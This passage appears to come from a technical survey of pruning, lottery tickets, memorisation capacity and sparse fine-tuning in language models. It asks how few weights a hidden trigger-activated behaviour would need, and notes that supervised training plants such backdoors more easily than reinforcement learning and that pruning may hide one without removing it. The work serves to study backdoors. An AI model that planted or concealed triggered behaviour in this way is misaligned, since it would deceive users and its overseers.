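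The reported range, 40% to 90% of weights deleted, is somewhat generous. The WNLI result is weak evidence because always giving the most common answer scores 56%, which is better than full BERT. If a subnetwork must equal or beat full BERT's average score, the share of weights that can be deleted drops from 90% to 70% for QQP and from 40% to 20% for SQuAD. Excluding WNLI, the range across tasks is then 20% to 70%. For most of these tasks, a subnetwork that meets this standard needs at least half of the model's weights.

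Chen and colleagues took subnetworks found on one task, with 70% of the weights deleted, and trained each on the other tasks. Most did worse than the subnetwork found on the new task itself. Of the eleven source tasks, including the original word prediction, only three gave subnetworks that transferred to more than two others. When a drop in performance of 2.5 points was allowed, subnetworks from seven source tasks transferred to at least half of the others.

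The subnetwork for word prediction was the exception, doing at least as well on every task as that task's own subnetwork. Chen and colleagues call it universal because it matches other pruned networks, but it can still fall short of full BERT. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, it scored about 47 and full BERT scored 54.5. The amount of training data does not explain why it transferred so well. When they cut its training set to 8,576 examples, the number CoLA has, it still scored 44.2 on CoLA, compared with 39.4 for CoLA's own subnetwork.

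Overlap between masks was a poor predictor of how well they transferred. The masks for the ten language tasks shared more than 90% of their deleted weights but transferred badly, while the word-prediction mask overlapped less with the others and transferred best. High overlap would be expected if fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, because the weights that were smallest after pretraining would still be the smallest after fine-tuning. Masks with 90% overlap can still differ in many weights. For example, if two masks each delete 77 million of BERT's weights and their Jaccard index (overlap divided by union) is 0.9, each deletes about 4 million weights that the other keeps.

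### When the mask hardly matters

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, studied the parts of a network that pruning would discard. They pruned fine-tuned BERT in two ways, removing either single weights or whole attention heads and neuron blocks, and stopped just before the score fell below 90% of the full model's. For each resulting "good" subnetwork, they made two others of the same size, one chosen at random and a "bad" one built from the discarded parts. They then reset all three to their pretrained values and fine-tuned them again.

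Pruning single weights gave the expected order, with good subnetworks performing best, random ones next and bad ones worst. With whole heads and blocks, random subnetworks mostly did as well as good ones, and even the bad ones remained trainable. The bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 across nine tasks, about the same as older language models built from scratch for these tasks. A randomly pruned BERT of the same size with random weights averaged 0.52. So the parts of BERT that a fine-tuned model needs least still contain much that is useful for the same task.

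The comparison makes the bad subnetworks look better than they are. Most of the good subnetworks kept more than half of the model, so there were not enough discarded parts to build a bad subnetwork of the same size. The team filled the gap with a random sample of parts from the good subnetwork. If the good subnetwork keeps 60% of the model, for example, a third of the bad one has to come from the good one.

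The good subnetworks also varied between runs. The team repeated each search five times with the same pretrained weights but a different random start for the small output layer that fine-tuning adds. The sets of surviving heads agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.15 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At any stage of pruning, most heads had low importance scores, so many different choices would have done about equally well. A researcher who ran the search only once might therefore conclude that the skill is stored in the heads it found, but a second run would find a different set.

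### What a ticket preserves

If different subnetworks can do the same job, a lottery ticket may preserve something more general than a set of weights. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) looked for such a property in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, using networks small enough to interpret, most with 16 or 32 hidden neurons. The networks had to output "yes" if all four inputs in at least one of several groups were on.

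A neuron can detect when all four inputs in a group are active by giving each a positive weight and subtracting an offset. With weights of 1 and an offset of 3, four active inputs give 1 and three give 0. Bebchuk and Shavit call such a pattern of signs a code. In their networks, an extra layer mixes the inputs first, so even a compact computation can show no clear pattern in the raw weights. The codes appear only after multiplying the weights by the mixing matrix.

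In the run described most fully, the trained network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest 25% of the trained weights reduced accuracy to 72.5%. Resetting those weights to their starting values raised it to 85.6% before any retraining, an effect similar to that of the untrained subnetworks edge-popup finds. Retraining then raised it to 96.3%. The retrained network used the same kinds of code for the same groups of inputs, but often in different neurons. In one case, a group's code began in a neuron that would have ended up with four codes, and training rebuilt it in a neuron with fewer.

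Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that the ticket preserves several workable arrangements. A good mask leaves many neurons close to a useful code, and training determines which of them to use, partly by avoiding interference between codes that share a neuron. This is consistent with the weak agreement between BERT's good subnetworks, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same. Bebchuk and Shavit say their account covers small networks computing Boolean formulae and may not extend to larger ones.

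*Disentangled Lottery Tickets* (Nasif, Jahin and Mridha, 2025) proposes training two copies of a network from the same starting weights on different classes of image, such as animals and vehicles, and pruning each copy separately. Weights that survive in both copies would form a "core" ticket for general features such as edges, and weights that survive in only one would form a "specialist" ticket for its classes. If the weights did divide this way, it would support the idea that particular skills have their own parameters.

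It is a research proposal, however, and its claims are predictions. The instability in BERT suggests that any test would need a control in which two copies are trained on the *same* classes in different random orders. These copies will also disagree about some weights, and only disagreement beyond that level could reflect specialisation. The design also trains a separate network on each set of classes, so even a positive result would not show how one network that learns both would arrange them.

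### From a whole task to a second behaviour

The size of a ticket is a poor estimate of how many weights a hidden behaviour would need, because a ticket does its whole task with every other weight set to zero, whereas a hidden behaviour is added to a model that already works. BERT's ticket for MNLI keeps about 33 million weights, but these have to supply everything the task needs, including a general ability to process English. An added behaviour could reuse that ability, as the Gaperon trigger does.

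The 15-point loss on MNLI with random masks is also not evidence that an *added* behaviour needs specially chosen parameters. Deleting a random 70% of BERT's weights destroys much of what the model learned in pretraining before the new training begins. This damage does not occur if the weights outside the trained subset are kept frozen at their pretrained values.

The transfer results also don't show that one network can hold two skills without conflict. Chen and colleagues reset each subnetwork to its pretrained values before training it on the next task, so they didn't test whether it could keep the first skill while learning the second. Ticket studies generally score a subnetwork only on the task it has just learned, not on whether its other skills are unchanged. A ticket trained on film reviews could have lost the ability to answer questions, and its film-review score would not reveal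 the loss.

Prasanna and colleagues found that the heads and blocks they pruned from BERT could still learn, which is the closest result to direct support. But pretraining had shaped those parts too, and they were pruned because a model fine-tuned on a single task could do without them. A model that has to keep all its other skills may need them.

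## Measurements of spare capacity in language models

Retraining lets a pruned network repair some of the damage, so a winning ticket is only an indirect sign of how many weights the original model could spare. Researchers measure spare capacity in large language models more directly by deleting weights without retraining, counting the bits a model can memorise, counting the free parameters that fine-tuning needs, or discarding part of the weight change from fine-tuning. A model can have a lot of spare capacity by one measure and little by another.

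### Deleting weights without retraining

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) deleted 50% to 60% of the weights in OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, the largest open models of the time, with little loss of accuracy. The process took under 4.5 hours per model. Deleting the smallest weights, as most lottery-ticket studies do, preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to 10% of weights deleted, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

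SparseGPT works on one layer at a time. It runs sample text through the model, records the layer's inputs X, and looks for a mask M and adjusted weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

which is the total squared change in the layer's outputs. After each deletion it adjusts other weights in the same row to compensate. Suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs by 2 and 3, and the inputs are nearly always equal. SparseGPT can delete the 2 and raise the 3 to 5. Like either of the two weights of 3 that together computed 6x, the deleted weight was surplus but not idle.

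Wanda, the method in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), deletes weights without adjusting the ones that remain. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights for each output. A weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 50 therefore scores higher than a weight of 2 with a typical input of 1. Because the remaining weights are not changed to compensate for the deletions, Wanda gives clearer evidence that the deleted weights contributed little, at least on the sample text.

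Both methods fail at higher sparsity. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares them on OPT-125M by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The intact model scores 27.6, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens.

| Weights deleted | Smallest weights | Wanda | SparseGPT | ETAPS, a gradual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
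| 50% | 200 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 30.8 |
| 70% | 3,855 | 344 | 234 | 42.9 |
| 90% | 6,513 | 4,333 | 6,987 | 79.8 |

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that the collapse comes from the one-shot methods, which use little compute, and not from a limit of the models. It cites an iterative method that kept a model working after removing 90% of its weights. Results from one-shot pruning may therefore underestimate how small a model could become. But the more a method adjusts the remaining weights, the less we can learn from it about what the deleted weights did.

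Larger models lose less performance when pruned. Frantar and Alistarh found this within the OPT and BLOOM families, and *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same for Qwen3, a newer family. At 20% pruning, the average benchmark score fell from 72.1 to 71.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 65.4 to 63.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

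However, this spare capacity is spread through the network rather than contained in whole layers. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), Qwen3-8B reasoned about as well as before with up to 20% of its individual weights deleted. Removing a single layer, which holds only 2.7% of the weights, substantially harmed its reasoning.

### Damage that perplexity misses

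Perplexity averages over ordinary text, so it can hide the loss of a particular skill. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) found that the perplexity of the Vicuna models barely changed until pruning had removed 45% to 60% of the weights. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark from the 2023 paper, performance on tasks that need factual knowledge already drops when 25% to 30% of the weights are removed. Models pruned by deleting a fixed number of weights from every small group lost over 97% of their accuracy on one set of factual questions.

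In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the pruning method Wanda to delete half the weights of Qwen3-8B and then asked it questions in several languages. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. Someone who tested only in English would have concluded that half the model was spare, even though its accuracy in Swahili depended on weights in that half.

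The pruned model could still give many of the lost answers when it was prompted or sampled differently. Of the Swahili questions that the intact model could answer both with and without a list of options, the pruned model could answer 39% only with the list. In such cases, across languages, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the pruned model's choices, just too low to appear. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, pruning reduced the chance that at least one was right only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Pruning might suppress a hidden behaviour in the same way, so that it disappears from tests but returns under different sampling settings or a slightly different prompt.

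Pruning also causes hidden damage in reasoning models. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), pruned models sometimes reached the right answer and then repeated themselves without giving it as their final answer. Which parts of a model look spare depends on what the researcher measures. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compared two ways to choose which attention heads to remove from two small reasoning models. Judging heads by their importance to the final answer, instead of to the reasoning before it, lowered accuracy by 28 and 32 points, and perplexity did not accurately reflect the damage.

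A rare behaviour may even survive pruning better than common ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared three small models before and after pruning, using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into separate features. In 15 of 17 conditions, features that were active less often were much more likely to survive. The Swahili result suggests the opposite, so rarity alone does not determine what pruning removes. Still, there is no reason to assume that pruning will remove a trigger just because ordinary text never uses it.

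Some models depend on a few weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a single weight in Mistral-7B to zero. The model's score on ARC-Easy, a four-option multiple-choice science test, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is about chance. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. Those five may still have such "super weights", because their weights were chosen only by size, while the ones in Mistral-7B and OLMo-1B came from an earlier study that traced unusually large activations.

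Zeroing a super weight would stop almost any behaviour, hidden or not. If zeroing a weight stops a behaviour, that is therefore little evidence that the behaviour is located there, unless the model's other skills remain intact.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Another approach is to fill a model with information and measure how much it retains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies, with facts drawn at random from lists of known length. For example, a birthday drawn from 67,200 possible dates carries log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and designs levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, while GPT-2 models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

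Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens. A model that gives a string x the probability p(x) can compress it to −log₂ p(x) bits. Because random strings contain no pattern to learn, any saving over the string's original information content must come from memorisation. On average, the models stored 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, and the paper's headline estimate is 3.6.

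These estimates depend on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter when small transformers memorised random labels. All three studies trained models from scratch, so they measured total capacity, not the capacity left in a model that has already learned a great deal. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, far less than its training set, so it seems unlikely to have much unused capacity.

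The most relevant measurement for an added behaviour therefore starts from a trained model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, froze two Qwen2.5 models and trained LoRA updates to memorise random strings. The updates stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained number, and the figures were still rising when training stopped. So a model that already holds other knowledge can store more, though Tan and colleagues did not measure what it lost as a result.

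Suppose someone wants to store a hidden behaviour in 0.01% of a model with 8 billion parameters, which is 800,000 weights. The trigger is 5 tokens long and the response is 20 tokens long, both drawn from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Each token takes at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, so the trigger and response together take at most about 425 bits.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Bits in 800,000 weights | Trigger–response pairs that would fit |
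|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.6 million | 1,500 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 0.8 million | 1,900 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 1.6 million | 3,800 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 2.9 million | 6,800 |

Even the lowest estimate of spare capacity is over a thousand times what one short trigger and response need. At 2 bits per parameter, the pair would fit in 213 weights, so storage is not the obstacle.

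But this treats the behaviour as a fact to look up, when the model also has to recognise the trigger wherever it appears, ignore near misses and pass a signal to the place where the response begins. The length of a description is a poor measure of this work. "The number in the prompt is prime" takes about ten tokens to write, but checking it takes arithmetic. If the model already computes the condition for some other purpose, training may only have to link it to the response. Otherwise, training also has to build the computation, and we cannot use bits per parameter to predict how many weights that will take.

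The training method also limits what a model can store. Tan and colleagues planted secrets such as "What is the code of user80400?", with the answer "49", in the training data of a small Qwen2.5 model. Each question works like a trigger and its answer like the triggered response. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the given answers, stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, the model got it right in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts. An attacker can therefore plant an arbitrary response far more easily with supervised training than with rewards, which work best on things the model already does occasionally.

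### Few free parameters, many changed weights

Fine-tuning can also succeed with very few adjustable numbers. The usual way to measure this comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They did not train a network's D weights directly, but set them to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the starting weights, z is a short list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a chosen standard, usually 90% of the performance of ordinary training. For a digit classifier with 199,210 weights, it was about 750.

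*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer, 2020) measured how few trained numbers language models need to learn a task. According to Subramanian and colleagues, 200 were enough for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to reach 90% of its full performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same. That threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because always answering "yes" on MRPC is correct about two-thirds of the time.

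*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84% respectively.

Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight table W to

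W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions already present in W, the Pᵢ are small fixed random tables, and only the vᵢ are trainable. Several weight tables share the same vᵢ, so a model with nearly 200 such tables needs only 13 trainable numbers. Like other low-rank updates, this one can change every entry in a table, so 26 bytes can describe changes throughout the model.

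Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits, too few to specify the arbitrary trigger and response in the 425-bit example above, yet enough to greatly improve mathematical reasoning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that the model already has the knowledge and training only changes its style, for instance by making it write longer answers. Some of the gain may also reflect the test conditions. In a second set of experiments in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%. On harder tests, the average over six benchmarks still rises from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

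This suggests that switching on something a model can already do may take almost no capacity, while storing arbitrary new content takes more. A hidden behaviour could involve either. However, the evidence so far comes from mathematics and from changes meant to apply to every prompt, whereas a hidden behaviour also has to stay off when the trigger is absent.

Training a few individual weights is a stricter test of sparsity. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1B, which scored 60.7% on ARC-Easy before training. When they trained between 100 and 8,192 of its super weights, the weights the model depends on most, and froze everything else, accuracy fell to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, and a LoRA update to those layers, with 1.31 million trained parameters, raised it to 68.8%. The 64.2% and 68.8%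 figures come from one run each. These results suggest that a very sparse set of weights can learn something useful, but that super weights are a poor choice for this training.

### Discarding most of a fine-tuning change

Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more weights than seem necessary. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version to find how much each weight had changed. Its method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets a random share p of these changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). DARE could often drop 90% of the changes, and 99% in some large models, with little effect on the skill that fine-tuning had taught.

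The arithmetic explains why this can work. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's input by the sum of δᵢxᵢ over all its incoming weights. If DARE drops 90% of the terms and multiplies the others by 10, the sum stays the same on average. Its random error has a standard deviation of

√(p / (1 − p)) × √(sum of (δᵢxᵢ)²)

With 4,096 equal terms of the same sign, dropping 90% gives an error of about 5% of the sum, and dropping 99% gives about 16%. Terms with mixed signs partly cancel, which makes the relative error larger. Even then, the error does little harm if the changes are tiny compared with the pretrained weights, as they usually are after supervised fine-tuning. DARE failed when the changes were larger, as after a long period of further pretraining.

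The DARE result suggests that a fine-tuned skill is not confined to a particular 10% of the weights, although people sometimes take it as evidence that it is. DARE chooses which changes to keep at random, so if someone divided the changes at random into ten groups, any one group, multiplied by ten, should work about as well as all ten together. A sparse change that carries the skill therefore exists, but DARE makes each surviving change ten times as large as it was after training.

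Subramanian and colleagues found similar redundancy in LoRA updates. They identified the 1,000 positions that changed most in a trained update to OLMo-1B, then trained again with those positions frozen. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% without freezing. If hidden behaviours are equally redundant, undoing the largest changes may not remove them. Neither experiment tested a behaviour that depends on a trigger. Such a behaviour might rely more on a few large changes than a general skill does.

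### Less room after longer training

Spare capacity also depends on how much a model has already learned. One sign of this is how precisely its weights must be stored. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce the knowledge their models stored, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

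*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) measured how this damage grows with training. It models the increase in loss from rounding as

δ = C · (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits left per weight, and C, a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. More training data makes rounding more harmful at every model size, and more parameters make it less harmful. If a were 0.5, for example, four times the data would double the damage. Beyond some point, further training even makes the rounded model *worse*, because rounding then costs more than the extra data gains. The proposed explanation is that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it.

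*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower after instruction tuning than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Random changes to the weights also harmed heavily trained models more. The paper's theoretical analysis predicts the most damage when the fine-tuning task is unlike the pretraining data, as many hidden behaviours would be.

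Pruning results fit this pattern loosely. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), deleting half the weights with Wanda left Mistral with a perplexity of 9.8 and Llama-3 with 55.6. Llama-3 had an unusually large training set for its size, but the two models differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show whether the training set caused the gap.

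These studies measure fragility, which is not quite the same as a lack of storage. A heavily trained model may still have room for a 425-bit secret but lose more of its other skills when fine-tuning adds it. The loss should depend on how many weights change. Rounding and random noise disturb every weight, so a change confined to 800,000 of 8 billion weights could do much less damage.

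## Experiments that assign behaviours to chosen parameters

Even if a model has room for a new behaviour, training may not be able to put it in a few chosen weights. Several studies have directly tested whether it can, and some also measured the effect on the network's other skills.

### Pruning a network to make room

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, used a network's surplus weights to teach it new tasks. They started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and followed these steps:

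1. Delete the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer, then retrain the rest to recover accuracy.
2. Freeze the surviving weights.
3. Train the deleted weights, starting from zero, on a new task. The frozen weights stay switched on, so the new task can build on what the network already computes.
4. Delete the smallest 75% of the new task's weights, retrain the others and freeze them too.
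5. Return to step 3 for the next task.

The pruned layers hold 134 million weights. When step 1 prunes 50% of them, ImageNet keeps 67 million, the second task gets about 17 million and the third about 13 million, leaving about 37 million for a fourth. The table gives the percentage of images each method misclassified.

| Task | Train only a new output layer | PackNet, 50% pruned first | PackNet, 75% pruned first | Separate network per task |
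|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 29.33 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 25.72 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 18.08 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 10.09 | 9.75 | 8.65 |

ImageNet accuracy drops only at the first pruning, because later training cannot change the weights used for ImageNet. Tasks added later do worse because they have fewer weights to use. The error on cars was 16.0% when the team added that task first and 19.9% when they added it third.

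A new task did not need many weights of its own. When Mallya and Lazebnik kept only a tenth of the weights they had trained for a new task, which amounted to 5% of the network, the error rose from 15.8% to 17.8% on cars and from 24.1% to 24.7% on birds. However, training freed weights only in the last few layers gave much worse results than training them in every layer.

### One network and thousands of masks

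Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, kept the weights of one random network fixed and searched for masks as edge-popup does, one for each task. Their largest test had 2,500 tasks, each using the MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Accuracy was about 93.5%, compared with 94.7% for separately trained networks. They also split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each. The masks scored 89.6% and took up 195 megabytes, while separate networks scored 92.6% and took up 10.2 gigabytes.

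As with edge-popup, the masks hold the learned information, and 2,500 masks can hold up to 2,500 bits for each weight in the network. These results therefore provide little evidence about how much a single set of weights can hold.

*ImpressLearn* (2022) points out that keeping masks separate prevents interference between tasks but also keeps learning on one task from helping with another. Wortsman and colleagues partly avoided this by starting the search for each new mask from the average of the earlier ones. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, another set of small images, this raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.7%, about the same as separate networks.

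### Why switching masks matters

PackNet and the supermask method both apply a different mask for each task at run time. In PackNet, the user says which task to run, and the program switches off the weights that belong to later tasks. Wortsman and colleagues can also infer the task from the input. They run the network with a blend of all the masks,

W ⊙ (α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + αₖMₖ)

where W is the fixed weights, each Mᵢ is one task's mask and every αᵢ starts at 1/k. They then calculate which αᵢ would, if increased, make the output more confident fastest, and use that mask alone. One image was enough to pick the right mask out of 2,500. The method had trouble with harder and more varied tasks, because networks can be confident on the wrong one.

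A language model with a hidden behaviour normally uses the same weights on every prompt, so the weights that carry the behaviour are always on. Mallya and Lazebnik say that PackNet cannot run all its tasks at once. Weights added later can disrupt an earlier task even when that task's own weights are frozen. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from the frozen weights and −3 from the later ones. With the later weights switched off, it outputs 2. With them on, its total input is −1 and it outputs 0, which is the wrong value for the earlier task.

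They also tried a version that can run every task at once. It frees whole filters, the groups of weights that act as neurons in an image classifier, and cuts every connection from new filters to old ones. The old filters then compute exactly what they did before, while the new ones can still use their outputs. But only about 30% of the filters could be removed without substantially harming ImageNet accuracy, and 3,730 of those 4,000 were in the last few layers. That left room for one extra task, which the network learned poorly. The error on birds was 35.7%, hardly better than the 36.8% from training only a new output layer.

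A small trigger in a large language model might need far fewer parameters than a bird classifier in VGG-16. But PackNet gives each task its own output layer, whereas a hidden behaviour would also have to share its output with every other skill and leave that output unchanged until the trigger appears.

### Lottery Ticket Adaptation

Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024), in *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, tested training only some of a language model's weights while still using all of them to run the model. Their method, LoTA, fine-tunes the whole model on a task and marks the 10% of weights that changed most. It then resets every weight to its pretrained value and trains only the marked ones, keeping the other 90% frozen. Later studies used other ways to choose which weights to train. For example, they retrained regions found by grafting (copying a few fine-tuned weights into the original model)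 or the weights that reinforcement learning had changed.

On instruction following, Mistral-7B scored 19.0% with both LoTA and full fine-tuning, and 15.3% with LoRA. The score is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to its own, corrected for length. LoTA trained 10% of the model's weights, which is still about 700 million. When Panda and colleagues trained only 1%, the score fell to 13.1%, or to 17.4% if they narrowed the mask in two stages.

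They then taught the instruction-following model a second task using LoTTO, a variant that picks the second mask only from weights that the first task left unchanged.

| Second task | Instruction following after full fine-tuning twice | After LoTA, then LoTTO | Second task, full fine-tuning | Second task, LoTTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 15.2 | 17.8 | 58.3 | 59.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.2 | 16.5 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
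| Maths, science questions and database queries | 0.5 | 15.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Restricting which weights could change greatly reduced forgetting, but only partly because the two tasks used separate weights. In the school maths test, the model still scored 17.7 after learning the first task with LoTA and the second with ordinary fine-tuning, which can change any weight. Separate weights helped more with the mixed tasks, where the equivalent scores were 15.9 with them and 11.5 without them.

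Instruction following fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points even with separate weights. The smallest loss could be chance, but the larger ones are what we would expect from the ReLU example. A skill can change even when its weights are frozen if other weights feed into the same computation.

In a safety test, the instruction-tuned model refused 93% of harmful requests. After further training on 100 harmful examples, it refused 19% with full fine-tuning and 63% with LoTTO. The harmful examples directly train the model against refusing, so the lost refusals are not accidental damage. Yet the model lost about a third of its refusals with LoTTO even though LoTTO left unchanged every weight that the original instruction training had changed.

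Panda and colleagues also found that masks for different tasks overlap considerably. If each skill had its own parameters, we would expect less overlap. Perhaps certain weights change most whatever the task. The overlap let the team reuse one LoTTO mask, made for school maths, in all the tests above. But overlap is a disadvantage when merging models (adding together the changes from two separate fine-tuning runs), because the changes can interfere with each other. Merging an instruction-following model with a maths model gave an average score of 38.5% with LoTA and 36.7% with full fine-tuning. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, try to reduce this interference by using a different sparse mask for each task inside a LoRA update.

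### Training random weights

Despite this overlap, the choice of weights seems to matter. When Panda and colleagues used a random mask, LoTA's performance on instruction following, their hardest task, fell by 20%.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, found that training far fewer weights barely lowered scores. They trained randomly chosen weights in the query and value matrices of three OPT language models, using 1,000 examples for each of eleven tasks, such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. The table gives average scores.

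| Weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the largest model, 0.001% is about 130,000 weights. Earlier studies had treated random masks as a weak baseline, and Xu and Zhang attribute the difference between those results and their own to the learning rate. The sparsest masks worked best at learning rates as high as 0.1, which made other methods diverge. Panda and colleagues reused the settings from full fine-tuning, so a learning rate too low for a random mask may partly explain their 20% loss.

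Task difficulty probably matters too. Xu and Zhang warn that complex tasks may need more trained weights, and larger datasets needed more in their experiments. When they trained OPT-1.3B on all 27,300 examples of MultiRC, a reading test, it scored 81.2% with all weights trained, 80.1% with a random 0.1% of weights trained and 72.2% with a random 0.001%.

*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) also concludes that training randomly chosen weights is a valid way to adapt a language model. It then describes merging two Gemma-2B models, one trained on film reviews and the other on grammar, each with only 1% of its weights trained. But each task kept its own output layer, which makes this an easier test than having two behaviours share an output.

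A preliminary report extends the result to reinforcement learning. In *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, Adewuyi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to sort items alphabetically. Training only a random 1% of the weights worked as well as training all of them, and this held for three different random subsets. Training the 1% with the highest Fisher scores, which estimate from gradients how much each weight matters to the task, worked equally well. The random subsets and the Fisher subset had a Jaccard index (shared weights divided by all weights in either subset) of about 0.5%. This is the overlap expected by chance, since two unrelated 1% subsets share 0.01% of all weights and together cover 1.99%. The experiment used one small model and one easy task.

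How the chosen weights are spread seems to matter more than which weights are chosen. Xu and Zhang also trained whole columns of each weight matrix instead of scattered entries, and accuracy was lower and fell faster as they trained fewer weights. Sampreeth, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dual Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Finetuning Through Specialised Sparsification*, base their masks on expander graphs, which have few connections but no poorly connected parts. They report better accuracy than with random pruning, although they use the same mask in every layer.

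### What is special about any one subset

The arithmetic behind DARE also helps explain why so many subsets work, since a few weights can have the same effect as many if each changes more. To change the output as much as full training would, a random 1% of the weights must each move roughly 100 times as far. In Adewuyi's experiment, the random masks needed learning rates 50 to 100 times that of full training. The Fisher mask, which selects the weights that matter most, needed a rate only five times that of full training.

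Such high learning rates would normally make training unstable. Xu and Zhang analysed this for linear regression, where training is stable if the learning rate is below 2n/λ₁. The number of examples is n, and λ₁ is larger when the loss curves more sharply. Training only a share *p* of the weights multiplies λ₁ by roughly *p*, so training 1% of the weights can remain stable at a rate about 100 times higher.

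For simple tasks, then, the choice of subset matters little. A well-chosen subset learns at a lower learning rate, but the frozen weights supply most of what the task needs, and the trained weights only have to steer it. This is strong evidence that a sparse subset can be trained to produce a behaviour, at least when the pretrained model nearly has the skill already. It also makes it harder to show that a behaviour is localised in a particular subset, because thousands of different subsets might be able to carry it.

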